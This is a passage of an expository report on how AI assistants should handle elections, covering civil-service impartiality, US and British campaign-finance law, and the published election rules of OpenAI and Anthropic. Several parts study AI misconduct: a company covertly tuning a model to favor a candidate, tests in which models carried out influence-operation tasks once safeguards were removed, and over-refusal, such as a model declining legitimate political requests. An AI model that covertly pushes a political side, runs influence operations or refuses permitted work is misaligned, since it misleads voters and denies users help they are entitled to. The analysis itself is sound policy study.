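Much of the detail in these codes, including the grades, the permissions and the rule about mugs, is a compromise with officials' rights as citizens. An assistant has no vote and no private life, so a company can hold it to stricter reticence than the law imposes on any official without restricting anyone's political activity, though users who wanted to know its opinion do lose something. By the Management Code's tests, the assistant's post would be sensitive anyway, because it deals with the public all day and nobody could mistake whose opinion it was giving.

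Because an AI assistant has no private life, it also lacks a safeguard that civil servants have. The Education Department's employees could go to court when their employer put a partisan message under their names. If a company had its assistant blame one party for a shutdown, the assistant would have no rights to assert, so someone outside the company would have to notice.

### Opposing principals at once

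Butler served Heath and then Wilson, whereas an assistant may be helping both sides of the same mayoral race at the same time. The Scottish independence referendum of 2014 is a partial precedent. Rutter calls referendums "a different sort of challenge" to civil service impartiality. Before the Scottish vote, officials in London helped the British government argue for the union, while officials in Edinburgh, who belonged to the same civil service, drafted the Scottish government's case for leaving it. A parliamentary committee later criticised London for publishing advice from the Treasury's top official against sharing the pound, and Edinburgh for mixing one party's plans for government into an official document. It did not conclude that one service could never work for both governments.

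Each of those officials served one government, whereas an assistant serves many users, one per conversation, so the separation has to be between conversations.

Librarians serve people who disagree with each other every day. Under the American Library Association's code of ethics, they are supposed to keep their personal convictions separate from their professional duties, and a good librarian will find sources for a polemic without asking whether it should be written. But librarians mostly just find material, whereas Taylor wanted a recommendation.

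Lawyers go further, because they take the client's goal as given and work out how to reach it. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, representing clients does not mean endorsing their political views. English barristers generally can't turn down a case because they dislike the client, a principle known as the cab-rank rule. However, a lawyer can't act for both sides of a lawsuit, partly because each side has told its lawyer things that would help the other. An assistant can avoid that problem if nothing one user tells it reaches another. Lawyers also owe their clients undivided loyalty, which is harder for an assistant to copy. If it writes the best case for rent control for one user and the best case against it for another an hour later, it is loyal to each user only during their conversation.

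### Who holds the official to it?

Officials owe ministers this much service because ministers answer to Parliament. Users of an assistant answer to nobody for their politics. That is right when they vote, but it means their requests lack a minister's authority. Even for ministers, a duty of willing service has a known weakness, which is that it does not set limits on what officials will do. Yong (2026), in *Bureaucracy and Distrust*, recounts how Boris Johnson and his adviser Dominic Cummings considered ignoring a law that required Johnson to ask for a delay to Brexit. A senior official, Helen MacNamara, told them that the police would not be on their side, because "We all work for the Queen." Johnson sent the letter. Yong nevertheless finds the idea of a separate duty to the Crown inadequate, and expects that officials would eventually give in to a government determined to weaken democracy.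 The rules for an assistant would therefore have to state what it will not do for any user.

Bogdanor argues that officials are neutral because they are permanent, and he worries about plans by Reform UK, a right-wing party, to let ministers appoint and dismiss more of them. AI assistants lack this permanence. The companies that make them can change their own rules and retrain the assistants whenever they like, and their executives may favor one side in an election. The third reason in *Letter Carriers*, pressure on employees' careers, doesn't apply to a chatbot, but the fear of a political machine applies fairly well to a product that hundreds of millions of people consult.

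American experience suggests that written rules are not enough when senior officials break them. During Donald Trump's first term, the Office of Special Counsel recommended that he dismiss his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeatedly violating the Hatch Act, but he did not. In August 2026 the office filed disciplinary complaints against two federal employees, according to *‘Glaring violations’ of the Hatch Act by senior Trump officials* (Newhouse, 2026). But *Hatch Act complaints against Trump officials continue to pile up* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that, by September, complaints against senior officials had gone unresolved for nearly a year. A company that promises a neutral assistant and also judges whether it has kept that promise has less outside supervision than these officials do.

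## When does campaign-finance law treat advice as a political contribution?

Civil service codes keep officials from working on campaigns at public expense, and American campaign-finance law restricts companies in a similar way. Donors may be as partisan as they like, within limits on how much they give, but a company that stands between a donor and a candidate must not secretly add its own resources. An AI company that advises voters and donors is in that position, so it needs to know when its advice counts as a contribution to the candidate who benefits.

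The main federal rules come from the Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971, which the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces. They cover elections to Congress and the presidency. Mia Taylor's question about the mayor of Los Angeles fell mostly under state and city law, but a few federal bans, such as the one on foreign money, also apply to local races.

### Contributions

A contribution is a gift of money "or anything of value" made "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election. An expenditure is a payment for the same purpose, such as the fee for an advertisement. "Anything of value" covers in-kind contributions, which are goods or services that a campaign gets free or below the normal price. If a printer gives a candidate $2,000 worth of leaflets, the printer has contributed $2,000.

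The scope of "anything of value" is disputed. In *RFR v. FEC* (2023), a case about a group that wanted to give Ron DeSantis a list of his supporters, the court called the term "capacious". According to a statement in another FEC case, the term covers only things with a market price. On that narrower reading, a flattering answer from a chatbot might not count, since nobody currently sells such answers individually.

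Federal regulations bar corporations from contributing any amount to federal candidates (eCFR, *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity*). A company may sell to campaigns in the ordinary course of business at its usual price. When a product is free, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has asked whether the campaign gets it on the same terms as similar members of the public. A campaign worker who drafts a speech with a free chatbot has therefore not received an illegal contribution, as long as the other side's workers could do the same.

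### Independent spending and coordination

Since *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), corporations have been free to spend as much as they like on elections independently of the candidates. The FEC removed its own ban on such spending in 2014. By the FEC's (2014) definition, an independent expenditure expressly advocates the election or defeat of an identified candidate and is not made in cooperation with the candidate or at their request. "Vote for Smith" is express advocacy. Corporations and rich individuals can also give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that make only independent expenditures. One network of super PACs has raised over $125 million from investors in AI, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026).

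A US corporation may endorse a candidate. The announcement is neither a contribution nor an expenditure if the company does not coordinate it with the campaign and spends almost nothing on it beyond a press release to its usual media contacts. In Britain, Ofcom's Code bars the company behind a channel from expressing its political opinions in its programmes.

Spending that is coordinated with a campaign counts as a contribution. To decide whether a communication is coordinated, the FEC looks at who paid for it, what it said, and how the payer and the campaign dealt with each other. Under the eCFR's *What is a “coordinated communication”?*, a message must meet at least one content standard and one conduct standard. Most of the content standards apply only to a "public communication". On the internet, the FEC's *Internet Communications* (2006) limited that term to advertisements placed for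 a fee on another person's website.

That leaves out most of what a company publishes on its own site. But the costs of producing free online material can still count as contributions. Correct the Record, a super PAC, coordinated with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign and argued that its work was exempt because the results appeared free on the internet. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the FEC had applied the internet exemption too broadly by accepting this argument for costs only loosely connected to a post.

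Political parties can now coordinate spending with candidates more freely than anyone else can. On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what a party may spend in coordination with its own candidates (FEC, *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional*, 2026). For a Senate candidate, those limits had ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800 depending on the state (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, thought that disclosure and other rules were enough protection against corruption, according to the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

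Justice Kagan objected in dissent that a donor could now give a party up to $500,000 to pay a candidate's expenses, even though the cap on giving to the candidate directly is $7,000 (Rock Fusco & Connelly, *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Law That Limits Coordinated Spending*). The decision did not change the individual limits (Covington, *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission*, 2026), and an AI company still may not coordinate its spending with a candidate.

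### Gmail's spam filter

A dispute about email is the best guide to how the FEC would treat a biased assistant. In April 2022, three Republican committees complained that Gmail's spam filter amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Joe Biden and other Democrats. They relied on a study in which researchers at North Carolina State University signed up 102 email accounts to the mailing lists of candidates from both parties in 2020.

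In accounts that the researchers left alone, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican emails to spam and 8.2% of Democratic ones. Outlook sent more Democratic emails to spam (95.8%) than Republican ones (75.4%). When the researchers moved every email in the spam folder to the inbox in a few Gmail accounts, the figures dropped to 5.34% for Republicans and zero for Democrats.

The FEC dismissed the complaint in January 2023 in *MUR 7991* (2023). Google had said that the filter applied to all bulk senders and existed to protect users from scams and malware, and so to protect its brand. The FEC found this credible. It was willing to assume that the disparity found by the study was real, and it noted that Google had not specifically explained the disparity. But a service that benefits one candidate is not a contribution if the company provides it for a genuine commercial reason. The FEC had reasoned the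 same way about Twitter, which in 2020 labelled tweets alleging election fraud and blocked links to material it believed stolen. Companies that sell to campaigns don't have to serve every ideology, as long as they choose their customers by objective business criteria.

The FEC therefore tests whether a company's aim is neutral. Google won its case even though its filter treated the parties very unequally, whereas GB News lost its case over the Sunak programme despite having planned to give Labour the same treatment. Applying one rule to everybody helps a company show that its motive is commercial, but the law does not require equal results.

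A company can easily pass this test if its own account of its motives is enough. The FEC closed the Google case without a full investigation because it saw too little evidence to justify one. Commercial and electoral motives can also coincide. If an AI company made its assistant favor a candidate who opposed regulating AI, it would be trying to influence an election to make money. That ought to count as an electoral purpose, since the profit depends on who wins, but none of the precedents in the Google decision involves such a plan.

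The dispute over spam filters continued in 2025, when the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission demanded an explanation from Google. Krebs on Security's *GOP Cries Censorship Over Spam Filters That Work* (2025), however, quotes spam experts who blame the filtering on the mailing habits of WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform. In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed might be unsafe, but did not warn them about ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026). By the FEC's reasoning, a genuine glitch is not a contribution, however much money it costs the Republicans. Martin (2025), in *Newer Problems in an Old, Broken Campaign Finance Regime*, uses the word "contra-butions" for platform moderation that blocks an opponent's fundraising.

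### Journalism and voter guides

Newspapers' endorsements of candidates aren't contributions. The Act exempts the cost of news stories, commentary and editorials, unless a party, political committee or candidate owns or controls the outlet. The FEC asks whether the publisher is a press entity and is acting as one, but doesn't require it to be neutral. The FEC applied the exemption to a company called Fired Up in *AO 2005-16*, an advisory opinion (a formal answer to someone who asks in advance whether a plan is legal). The exemption covered Fired Up's political websites because the company kept editorial control and news was one of the sites' main functions. Axios' *FEC tosses case against progressive news network* (2022) reports a later case that ended the same way.

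The closest precedent for an assistant involves Ethiq, an app that asked users for their opinions and used an algorithm to choose political news for them, including material about candidates who might share their views. The FEC's *AO 2016-01* (2016) gave Ethiq the press exemption and held that tailoring the content did not make it less journalistic. However, Ethiq planned to employ journalists and control its content as a newspaper editor would, and it promised not to support or oppose any candidate.

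An AI company has no journalist checking each answer. It could argue that post-training and the system prompt amount to editorial control, but it would then be presenting the answers as its own editorial product, which is hard to reconcile with a claim to have no political opinions.

Any corporation can publish a voter guide without the cost counting as a contribution or expenditure if it meets either of two sets of conditions. The looser set forbids express advocacy and coordinating the guide with candidates. The stricter set also forbids coordination, and it requires the publisher to give all candidates for the office an equal opportunity to respond, with some leeway in presidential races. Under the stricter set, the guide also may not give any candidate more prominence or substantially more space than the others, or carry an electioneering message, even through its scores or ratings.

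Because the looser set is enough, a company could publish a comparison that left out half the candidates. The rules for voter registration and turnout drives come closer to requiring equal service. The cost of a drive aimed at the public can avoid counting as an expenditure only if the company offers its help "without regard to the voter's political preference".

### An assistant names a candidate

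Suppose a user wants a Democratic Senate and asks an assistant which candidate in her state's primary has the best chance in November. If the assistant names one, the company that runs it has probably not made a contribution, because it provides the answer for a commercial reason, offers the same service to Republicans, and has not talked to the campaign.

If the assistant says "vote for Smith", that is express advocacy, and somebody could argue that the company has made an independent expenditure. The expenditure would be legal, and the main consequence would be a duty to report spending above $250 in a year on a given election. One answer costs a tiny fraction of that. It is unclear whether the FEC would add up the cost of thousands of answers, but calling them the company's advocacy would be odd when the same assistant recommends Smith's opponent to other users.

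The argument for treating advice as a contribution is a little stronger when the user asks only "whom should I vote for?", because the model then supplies the values and the answer looks more like an endorsement. But corporations are allowed to endorse candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024) found no federal statute or regulation that specifically addressed AI in campaigns. Nothing in the general campaign-finance rules seems to require a refusal either, so a company that has its assistant decline to name candidates needs a reason other than those rules.

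### A company tunes its model

If the company trains its model to favor Smith, and Smith's campaign asked for this or helped plan it, the company has a serious legal problem. The answers might not be "public communications", since nobody paid to place them on another company's site, so they might fall outside the test for coordinated communications. But the Act also treats other coordinated spending as a contribution, and the company spends money on its engineers' time. The ruling on Correct the Record makes it harder to argue that the work is exempt because the answers appear free online.

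If the company acts alone and its assistant urges people to vote for Smith, the company may spend without limit but should report the cost. The company could instead train the model to describe Smith's record a bit more warmly than her opponent's and never say "vote for". Without express advocacy or coordination, there is probably no contribution and nothing to report. The norm against secretly adding resources is weakest in this case, and users would find this kind of favoritism hardest to notice.

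Foreign nationals, including companies organised abroad, may not make independent expenditures in American elections at any level. A French or Chinese developer that had its model urge Americans to vote for Smith would violate this ban, which does not apply to American developers.

### A campaign pays for favorable answers

If Smith's campaign buys a place in an assistant's answers, the payment is the campaign's own expenditure, which it must report. The company makes no contribution if it charges the normal price, but a discount that other advertisers can't get is an in-kind contribution. The FEC (2026) summarises a suit alleging that cheap television advertising for a Republican Senate candidate in Nevada was such a contribution.

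Voters should also be able to see who paid for a political message. The FEC's *Internet Communication Disclaimers and Definition of “Public Communication”* (2022) expanded the term "public communication" to include messages that someone pays to place on another person's app, device or advertising platform. Such a message generally needs a disclaimer when a political committee pays for it.

A labelled advertisement beside the answer fits this rule easily. It is less clear how the rule applies if the campaign pays to change the answer itself, because the model writes different words for each user and the campaign never sees most of them. The disclaimer would then have to appear in every affected answer. Canada has a similar difficulty, because its law regulates online advertisements only if they have, or normally would have, a placement cost. In *Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin proposes counting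 payments to host or promote a political chatbot as placement costs, and requiring the chatbot's sponsor to keep a written record of what it may promote and which claims it must avoid.

### What a donor's adviser has to know

An adviser needs to know the limits on individual donors. For the 2025–26 election cycle they were:

| Recipient | Most that one person could give |
|---|---|
| Candidate for federal office | $3,500 per election, so $7,000 for a primary and a general election |
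| Political action committee that gives to candidates | $5,000 per year |
| State and local party committees | $10,000 per year, combined, in each state |
| National party committee, main account | $44,300 per year |
| Super PAC | No limit |

The FEC adjusts the candidate and national party limits for inflation every two years, so an assistant that relies on figures from its training will soon be wrong. National parties also have special accounts with higher limits, which is how Kagan's donor could reach such a large sum.

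Foreign nationals may not give to federal, state or local campaigns, though lawful permanent residents may. The regulations also forbid anyone from knowingly providing substantial assistance with a foreign donation. If a user mentions that he is on a student visa, an assistant that still makes his donation may put its company at legal risk. Straw donations are also illegal. A donor who has reached the limit can't give her brother money to donate in his name, and he can't knowingly let her use his name. Federal contractors may not contribute to federal campaigns or committees, including super PACs.

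A candidate's committee publicly reports the name, address, occupation and employer of anyone who gives it a total of more than $200 over the election cycle. Parties and other political committees do the same for anyone who gives them more than $200 in a calendar year. Non-profit groups that campaign as a secondary activity generally don't have to name their donors publicly, so their donors can have more privacy, but the public knows less about who paid.

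The company, like other corporations, also may not "facilitate" contributions by using its resources to raise funds for candidates. The regulation's examples of facilitation include handing out stamps and envelopes addressed to a campaign, but not giving out the campaign's address. A link to a donation page looks much like an address. An agent that fills in the form and sends the money is closer to the stamped envelope, but a company can defend it as an ordinary service to the donor. The FEC accepted a similar argument in 2011 from Democracy Engine, a firm that processed contributions at donors' request. An agent would be harder to defend if it brought up the donation without being asked, or if it worked for donors to only one party.

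### The bar on campaigning by charities

Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code exempts American charities from income tax on condition that they don't support or oppose any candidate in a political campaign, even by publishing a statement. A donor therefore can't help a candidate through a charity, and political contributions, unlike gifts to charities, are not deductible.

Charities may publish nonpartisan voter guides. In Revenue Ruling 2007-41, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) approves a hypothetical website with an unbiased guide and a link to every candidate's campaign, all presented in the same neutral way. The IRS judges a guide's content under a 1978 ruling, based on whether the questions show a bias and whether they cover a wide range of issues. A guide that covered only land conservation failed, although it never told anyone how to vote. So charities have to meet a stricter standard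 than companies do.

In another of the 2007 situations, a charity phones voters about the environment shortly before an election. Callers offer a lift to the polls to voters who agree with the challenger, but just thank those who agree with the incumbent and hang up. The IRS counts this as campaigning. A charity that ran an assistant would break the same rule if the assistant gave more help to users whose views the charity liked. The assistant probably also could not name a candidate for a user like Taylor, since the ban has no exception for people who ask.

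The IRS can change these rulings without Congress. In July 2025 it told a federal court in Texas that a church could discuss candidates with its own congregation, through its usual channels, without breaking the ban. That position concerned worship and did not change how the IRS treats voter guides, but a charity planning a guide for the next election should check for newer guidance.

### Britain

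In Britain, the Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 restricts who can donate to a party and limits campaign spending, but it sets no general cap on donations. As the Act stood in 2025, a party could accept more than £500 only from a permissible donor, such as a person on a UK electoral register, a trade union, or a company registered and doing business in the UK. In July 2025 the government proposed stricter checks on companies and other donors, so an adviser should look up the current rules.

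In Britain, services count as donations if a party gets them on better than commercial terms. An AI company with a real British business could still give a party free help, but the party would have to report it if its value was high enough. The same help would be illegal in an American federal race.

Companies and groups that campaign without standing for election are "non-party campaigners". They must notify the Electoral Commission before spending more than £10,000 on regulated campaigning in the run-up to a general election, and their spending is capped. Overseas groups that don't qualify to register may spend no more than £700. Spending counts if people could reasonably regard it as intended to influence voters, whatever the campaigner's stated motives. A company in Google's position would therefore have found it harder to rely on its own account of its motives.

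The British rule also requires published material to be available to the public or a section of it. It is uncertain whether millions of private conversations, each worded differently, would meet that requirement.

### A regulator without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to approve enforcement actions. It lost that quorum in spring 2025 and went through the 2026 midterms without it. As of 7 December, it had two members and a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). About a third of those cases were close to the five-year time limit for civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote that evening on two Republican nominees, whom a committee had approved on party lines (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Even with four members, the FEC often deadlocks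 along party lines.

The FEC also needs four members to issue advisory opinions. Ethiq used one to settle its status before it started, and Google obtained one in 2022 for a pilot programme that let campaign emails bypass its spam filter. Throughout the midterm campaign, no AI company could have obtained an opinion on whether its assistant's recommendations were expenditures.

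## What do the companies tell their models to do?

Without guidance from the Federal Election Commission, AI assistants operated during the 2026 midterms mostly under their makers' own rules. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how a model should behave, and the companies train their models to follow them. Usage policies cover what customers may do, and the companies enforce them by monitoring for misuse. A model's rules may allow it to write a campaign speech that the usage policy prohibits the customer from turning into a million personalised emails.

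### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, five days before the midterms. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version reorganises the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. The model should still be objective by default. According to a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like.

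The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old one and found them "philosophically and practically similar" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The political rules described here come from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), so some of the wording may have changed since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to these rules in the December 2025 and August 2026 updates.

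Every rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override "root" and "system" rules, while rules at lower levels are defaults. Objectivity is a "user-level" default, so a user can switch it off, but only by saying so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults like this one shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes".

Objectivity means different things for different questions. On factual questions, the model should follow the strongest evidence. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should give context without taking a stance, though it should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. When there are several significant views, it should present the best arguments for each and give them attention in proportion to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". This is close to the due weight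 that Ofcom asks of British broadcasters. But some popular claims have little evidence behind them, and the rule doesn't specify how much space to give them.

The Model Spec also lists "refusal to engage with controversial topics" as a way of steering users, under a heading that forbids the model to have an agenda. A model that answered every question about candidates with "I can't discuss politics" would therefore break OpenAI's rules.

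OpenAI says its models should generally provide one-sided work when users ask for it, such as an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys or a reply to "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." Developers who build products on the models have similar freedom. In one example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it does so when a user asks for its opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. The company has promised never to use system messages to "intentionally compromise objectivity" in ChatGPT, but this promise covers only intentional bias in OpenAI's own products.

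The main political prohibition is a root rule against producing advice or content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. The model may write a persuasive speech on why Candidate X is the best choice, because the speech is for a general audience. It should decline to write a letter that exploits a neighbor's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or a series of posts meant to stir up anti-government feeling among 18-to-25-year-olds in Britain.

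In the hardest of OpenAI's examples, a man who is thinking of voting for Candidate X asks the model to change his mind. He is 41, has two young daughters and cares about AI policy. OpenAI says the model should offer general arguments for Candidate Y and information relevant to his interests, but no argument tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. The distinction is narrow, since OpenAI's sample answer still includes a passage that begins "As a parent with young daughters".

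### OpenAI's election policy

OpenAI sets out its campaign rules in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), which it updated on 20 October. The company does not accept political advertisements in this election cycle. Nobody may use its products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may use the products for "responsible, human-directed work", such as internal briefings, planning, everyday writing, translation and compliance.

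The statement gives no number at which messaging becomes "scaled". Presumably ten thousand personalised texts count and one speech does not. A volunteer who asks for one leaflet and prints fifty thousand copies falls somewhere in between, but the model receives only the request for a leaflet. OpenAI's policies have also been inconsistent about campaigns in general. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) pointed out in June that the company's formal usage policy banned "any use" for political campaigning, while its election statement allowed some. The October update repeats the permission.

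None of this restricts an ordinary voter who wants advice. The ban on scaled messaging concerns what people send to others. OpenAI promises voters that ChatGPT will be objective by default "with the user in control". ChatGPT can easily do both when a user wants to understand a tax plan, but it is harder when the user wants to be told whom to vote for.

### What Anthropic tells Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters, so it relies more on the model's judgement than the Model Spec does. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Read literally, this standard would not allow a shorter account of a fringe position in an overview,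 whereas OpenAI's standard of proportionate attention would. On that reading, Anthropic's standard is more like the American equal time rule than like Ofcom's Code.

The company turns the principle into more specific instructions in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It lists six behaviors, which it also wrote into the system prompt for Claude.ai:

- avoid unsolicited political opinions, and lean towards balanced information
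- be accurate and comprehensive on any topic
- give the best case for most viewpoints when asked
- represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus
- prefer neutral terms to loaded ones
- treat a range of views with respect, and generally avoid unsolicited judgement or persuasion

For the third item, Claude should be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would accept. Anthropic admits that a system prompt is not foolproof, but has found that it makes a substantial difference.

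Because the first item uses the word "unsolicited", it doesn't clearly require Claude to withhold an opinion from a person who asks whom to vote for. Anthropic's character training does, by rewarding the model for answers that match written traits. One trait, which covers political parties, abortion and gun control, has Claude discuss different perspectives without taking sides, because "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". This is the reticence of a professional who deals with the public. Anthropic's comparison of Claude to a civil servant supports that reticence, but it doesn't give Claude a reason to refuse to help a user who has stated her political aims.

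Like OpenAI, Anthropic applies these standards to its own platforms. Customers who build on Claude through its programming interface may configure it to reflect their own values, as long as they obey the usage policy. Anthropic's summary of that policy lists bans on deceptive campaigning, fabricated digital material meant to sway political debate, voter fraud, tampering with voting systems and misleading claims about how to vote. The summary doesn't ban campaign messaging as such, at any scale, whereas OpenAI prohibits even some honest advocacy when it is produced in large volumes.

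Anthropic's traits and its policy are not fully consistent. Under another of the traits, Claude does not generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or be used for political ads. Yet in its April test, the company counted requests for campaign content as legitimate. Campaign content is meant to change people's views, so either "unduly" excludes very little or the trait is out of date. Anthropic published the traits in 2025 as examples from an experimental process and said that it revises them regularly.

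For that test, Anthropic wrote 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful requests, such as attempts to get election misinformation, and the other half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or civic engagement resources. A model passed by refusing the harmful requests and helping with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or with about one mistake.

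These scores are good evidence that the two models could tell obvious misuse from ordinary political work. It was sensible to include legitimate requests, because a model that refused everything would have scored only 50%. But Anthropic didn't report whether Claude wrote equally good campaign material for each party. And a request for a voting recommendation doesn't fit naturally into either half of the test, because it isn't misuse and people disagree about the correct response.

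Both models did slightly worse in longer simulated conversations that imitated influence operations, which are attempts to manipulate public opinion with fake personas or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Anthropic also tested whether its models could run such an operation by themselves. The latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place, but Opus 4.7 and another model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of them when safeguards were removed.

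Anthropic used a separate set of more than 600 prompts to check whether Claude searched the web when people asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. Anthropic also tests its models for political bias before each launch, as OpenAI does.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large companies have published much less about how their assistants should handle politics. On its elections page, Google promises links to official resources and says AI features can sometimes add context from several sources, but it does not discuss political bias. When Bernard tried some election queries in June, Google's ordinary search still gave no AI answers, in line with an older policy, while the Gemini app and the search engine's AI Mode responded. This restriction may not cover every question about voting, since States United had collected Google's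 AI summaries on voting earlier in the year.

So a Google user who asks for a voting recommendation may get a list of links or a written answer, depending on where she types the question. The list of links is in effect a refusal, though she may not notice, because a search page without an AI answer looks ordinary. Google's elections page does not settle what Gemini should tell her, or whether it should match her views to a candidate, write her an essay or help her decide whom to donate to.

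Meta's 2026 elections statement covers labels on AI-generated advertising, deceptive influence campaigns and the security of public figures' accounts. Bernard found nothing in it about safeguards for the Meta AI assistant. The acceptable-use policy for Llama, Meta's family of models, prohibits creating or promoting disinformation, which would rule out a dishonest essay for one side but not an honest one. Microsoft had published nothing new for the 2026 elections by June. Its 2023 commitments mostly concern deepfakes and reliable sources of voting information, and give no guidance on any of the four requests.

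xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear elections policy. Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok would happily endorse candidates. Like Google and Microsoft, xAI had therefore published no answer even to the open request for a recommendation. Some smaller companies have gone further than the large ones. Perplexity, for instance, which makes an AI search engine, prohibits using its product for political campaigns.

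### Four requests

Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to compare in detail. The table gives the most natural reading of their texts for a user of ChatGPT or Claude.ai.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| "Whom should I vote for?" | Balanced answer, with no preference of the model's own | Balanced answer, with no preference of the model's own |
| "Which candidate fits the views I've told you?" | Probably user-directed help, but without tailored persuasion | No direct rule |
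| "Write a persuasive essay for this side" | Yes, unless it targets particular people or groups or is part of scaled campaigning | Yes for most viewpoints, unless it is deceptive |
| "Where should I give money to help this party?" | No direct rule | No direct rule |

The two companies agree most closely on open requests, where the user has no candidate in mind. The 41-year-old in OpenAI's example already has one, so the question "Do you believe in affirmative action?" is a closer guide. The model may reply that it has no opinion and offer to set out the arguments. A user might still insist on a name. In another example, someone demands that the model pick a side in a debate, and it says it is flipping an imaginary coin. This procedure is neutral but gives the user no useful advice, and it would be worse than a refusal if a voter took the result seriously.

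The companies' texts are least settled on matching a candidate to a voter's stated views. OpenAI says it wants its models to help people "pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter, told Claude her politics and whom she wanted to stop. Given the same request, ChatGPT could, under that passage, take her aims as given and name the candidate who served them. But a reply that uses a voter's circumstances to give a reason to reject Candidate X looks a lot like the tailored persuasion that OpenAI forbids. OpenAI's worry about impostors also applies, since a campaign worker could type in the profile of a typical undecided voter and collect the arguments.

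The best way to reconcile the two is to distinguish reporting a match from arguing for it. A model can tell a voter that Candidate Y supports the three policies she listed without trying to make her care about them more. The 41-year-old father wanted his mind changed, whereas Taylor already knew what she wanted and asked how to get it. OpenAI's text permits this reading but doesn't spell it out, and a cautious model could refuse Taylor under a root rule she can't override. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new version's examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle hard cases. A worked example of a voter like Taylor would help more than another easy one.

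Memory makes this harder. The new Model Spec has a section on how the model should use earlier conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. A user might mention in March that she is a Democrat, then ask in October whom to vote for without repeating it. ChatGPT could rely on what she said instead of guessing at her politics, but she hasn't asked it to. It could solve the problem by asking her whether it should, which would take one extra message.

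Anthropic's six behaviors don't cover matching. Claude could give Taylor balanced information on every candidate, or it could name one for her and just as readily name another for a supporter of Spencer Pratt. Either policy would treat viewpoints in equal depth. Claude started by giving Taylor balanced information and ended by naming a candidate.

Persuasive essays are the easiest case, since both companies clearly want their models to write them. A student who asks for the case for a Republican tax plan should get a proper argument, and so should one who asks for the Democratic case. Anthropic promises the best case for "most" viewpoints but doesn't define the exceptions. An essay that either company's model writes for a student can also later be used in a campaign.

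OpenAI's election policy and the political rules in its October 2025 Model Spec don't mention political donations, and neither do Anthropic's April statement and its list of six behaviors. A model advising a donor therefore has to work by analogy. If giving to a party resembles voting for it, the model should decline to choose the side but may help once the user has chosen. If giving is a financial matter, a different rule in the Model Spec applies, under which the model should inform people without giving the definitive advice that a licensed professional would. For example, if a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, the model should offer the arguments for and against. This rule would be odd to apply to a Democratic donor who wants to know which Senate races are close, because there is no licensed profession the model could refer her to.

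The companies may also have interests of their own. Anthropic has announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, so a donor who asks Claude which candidates are good on AI is asking about an issue Anthropic has spent money on. OpenAI's Model Spec at least includes an example in which the model criticises OpenAI on request. None of Anthropic's six behaviors specifically covers this kind of conflict, though the general instruction to be accurate and balanced applies.

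OpenAI has somewhat clearer rules for an agent that makes the payment itself. Since September 2025, the Model Spec has required agents to act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, including costs, and to minimise actions that can't be undone. An agent should therefore get its user's approval before it sends $500 to a Senate campaign. OpenAI's published rules leave the model to decide whether it may suggest the campaign in the first place.

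## How do assistants answer when asked how to vote?

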